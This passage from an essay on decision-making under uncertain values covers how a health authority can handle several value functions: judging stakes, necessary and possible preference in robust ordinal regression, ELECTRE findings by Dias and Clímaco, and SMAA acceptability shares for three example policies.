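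The main difficulty is deciding who ranks the stakes, because value functions also differ on how high the stakes are. Suppose the authority considers closing a small ward for very sick patients, which would change the scores by 1 point under r₁ and 30 under r₂. A planner who holds r₁ would consider this minor and use the smallest set. If that set contains only functions close to r₁, r₂ has no influence on the decision that matters most to its holders. Hill's theory doesn't resolve this for the authority, since it covers a class of models with different definitions of stakes.

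The authority could assess the stakes using every function in the largest set and take the highest assessment. That protects the holders of r₂ but needs a common unit, and one adviser could get every decision classed as grave by exaggerating. Observable features are harder to manipulate, so the authority could instead require the largest set whenever a decision is irreversible, affects more than a certain number of people, or removes a service that has no substitute. Choosing these criteria is also a value judgement, but the authority can make it openly and before it knows which decisions will meet them.

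It should also judge related decisions together. If it makes twenty small cuts and the holders of r₂ lose 2 points from each, they lose 40 points in total, as much as the difference between B and A under r₂. If it judged the cuts separately, each might need to satisfy only the smallest set.

The order of confidence needs a different interpretation for each kind of membership. For guesses about one person's values, the authority can put the better-supported guesses in the smaller sets. For permissible rankings, it can put the ones that survived the most scrutiny in the smaller sets. Different people's values have no such order, since a resident with unusual values doesn't have a weaker claim to a hospital bed. So every set should include every person, and only the range of guesses about what each person wants should widen as the stakes rise.

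### Report how much of the set favours each policy

The last approach leaves the set as it is and reports what its members have in common. In *Exploring the consequences of imprecise information in choice problems using ELECTRE*, Dias and Clímaco (2002) follow Roy in calling a conclusion robust if it is true for every acceptable combination of parameters. Robust ordinal regression similarly considers all the value functions that fit a person's answers to some sample comparisons. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every such function ranks it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does.

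With w anywhere from 0 to 1, no policy among A, B and C is necessarily preferred to another. If the official then says that B is better than C, B becomes necessarily preferred to both A and C. Drawing these conclusions doesn't require a starting point or distance, and rescaling r₁ doesn't change them, because the set still contains the same rankings. Adding value functions can only remove necessary preferences, so the authority can see exactly which ones it would lose with a larger set.

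In the heart-allocation study's simulations, the policy that Zilberstein and colleagues optimised did better than the current US policy on five of the six goals. For example, it gained 10.1 years of life per donor instead of 4.5. It did worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles on average instead of 610. Only someone who gave distance a great deal of weight would prefer the current policy, and participants gave it an average weight of 0.04. The authority could therefore conclude that the optimised policy is better without knowing the precise weights, which matter more for choosing between two good replacements.

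Dias and Clímaco found that robust conclusions about pairs of options can conflict with robust conclusions about which option to recommend. They used ELECTRE, a family of methods in which one option outranks another if criteria with enough combined weight support it and no criterion vetoes it. In their example, option 2 outranked option 4 under all five weightings they sampled, and option 4 never outranked option 2. Yet the final shortlist always included option 4 and never option 2, because of how the other options affected the shortlist. Someone who looked only for robust winners would have recommended option 4, even though option 2 outranked it under every sampled weighting. Dias and Clímaco therefore look for robust conclusions about pairs of options.

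When few conclusions hold throughout the set, an analyst can report the share of the set in which each conclusion holds. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) does this by drawing weights at random and counting how often each option ranks first, second and so on. If w is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the shares are as follows.

| Policy | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 5.4% | 57.1% |
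| B | 50% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| C | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |

C would seem the weakest policy if we counted only first places, although it is never last and has the smallest maximum regret. A compromise often ranks first under few value functions even though it comes close to the best under many.

B's 50% depends on treating equal intervals of w as equally important, which nobody has justified, so it can't be read as an even chance that B is the right policy. If the adviser who supplied r₁ multiplies all its scores by 0.4, A's share of first places falls to about 19% and C's to 9%, while B's rises to 71%. The set still contains the same compromises between r₁ and r₂, but those that rank B first now cover more of the range of w.

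A share can have a clear meaning if the weighting does. If a survey found that 80% of residents had a w between 0.375 and 0.5, C would be the first choice of 80% of residents, even though it comes first in only 12.5% of the range. If the authority weights the functions by its own confidence, the shares reflect that confidence. A uniform draw reflects neither residents' values nor the authority's confidence, and is best treated as a description of the set. Repeating the calculation on several defensible scales would show which shares are stable enough to mention.

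Dias and Clímaco also consider ignoring a small fraction of the set to reach more conclusions. In their example, ignoring 5% added two conclusions, and ignoring 20% added a third. They warn that decision makers should see which combinations they ignore, since these might include the values they consider most suitable.

That warning is especially important when the members of the set are people's values, because people with strong commitments occupy its corners, which have the least volume. Suppose the authority draws weights uniformly over all mixtures of r₁, r₂ and r₃. Mixtures that give r₂ at least 90% of the weight make up only 1% of the set. With ten value functions instead of three, they would make up one billionth. A tolerance of 5% could therefore exclude everybody who cares almost entirely about the sickest patients, no matter how many such people live in the region.
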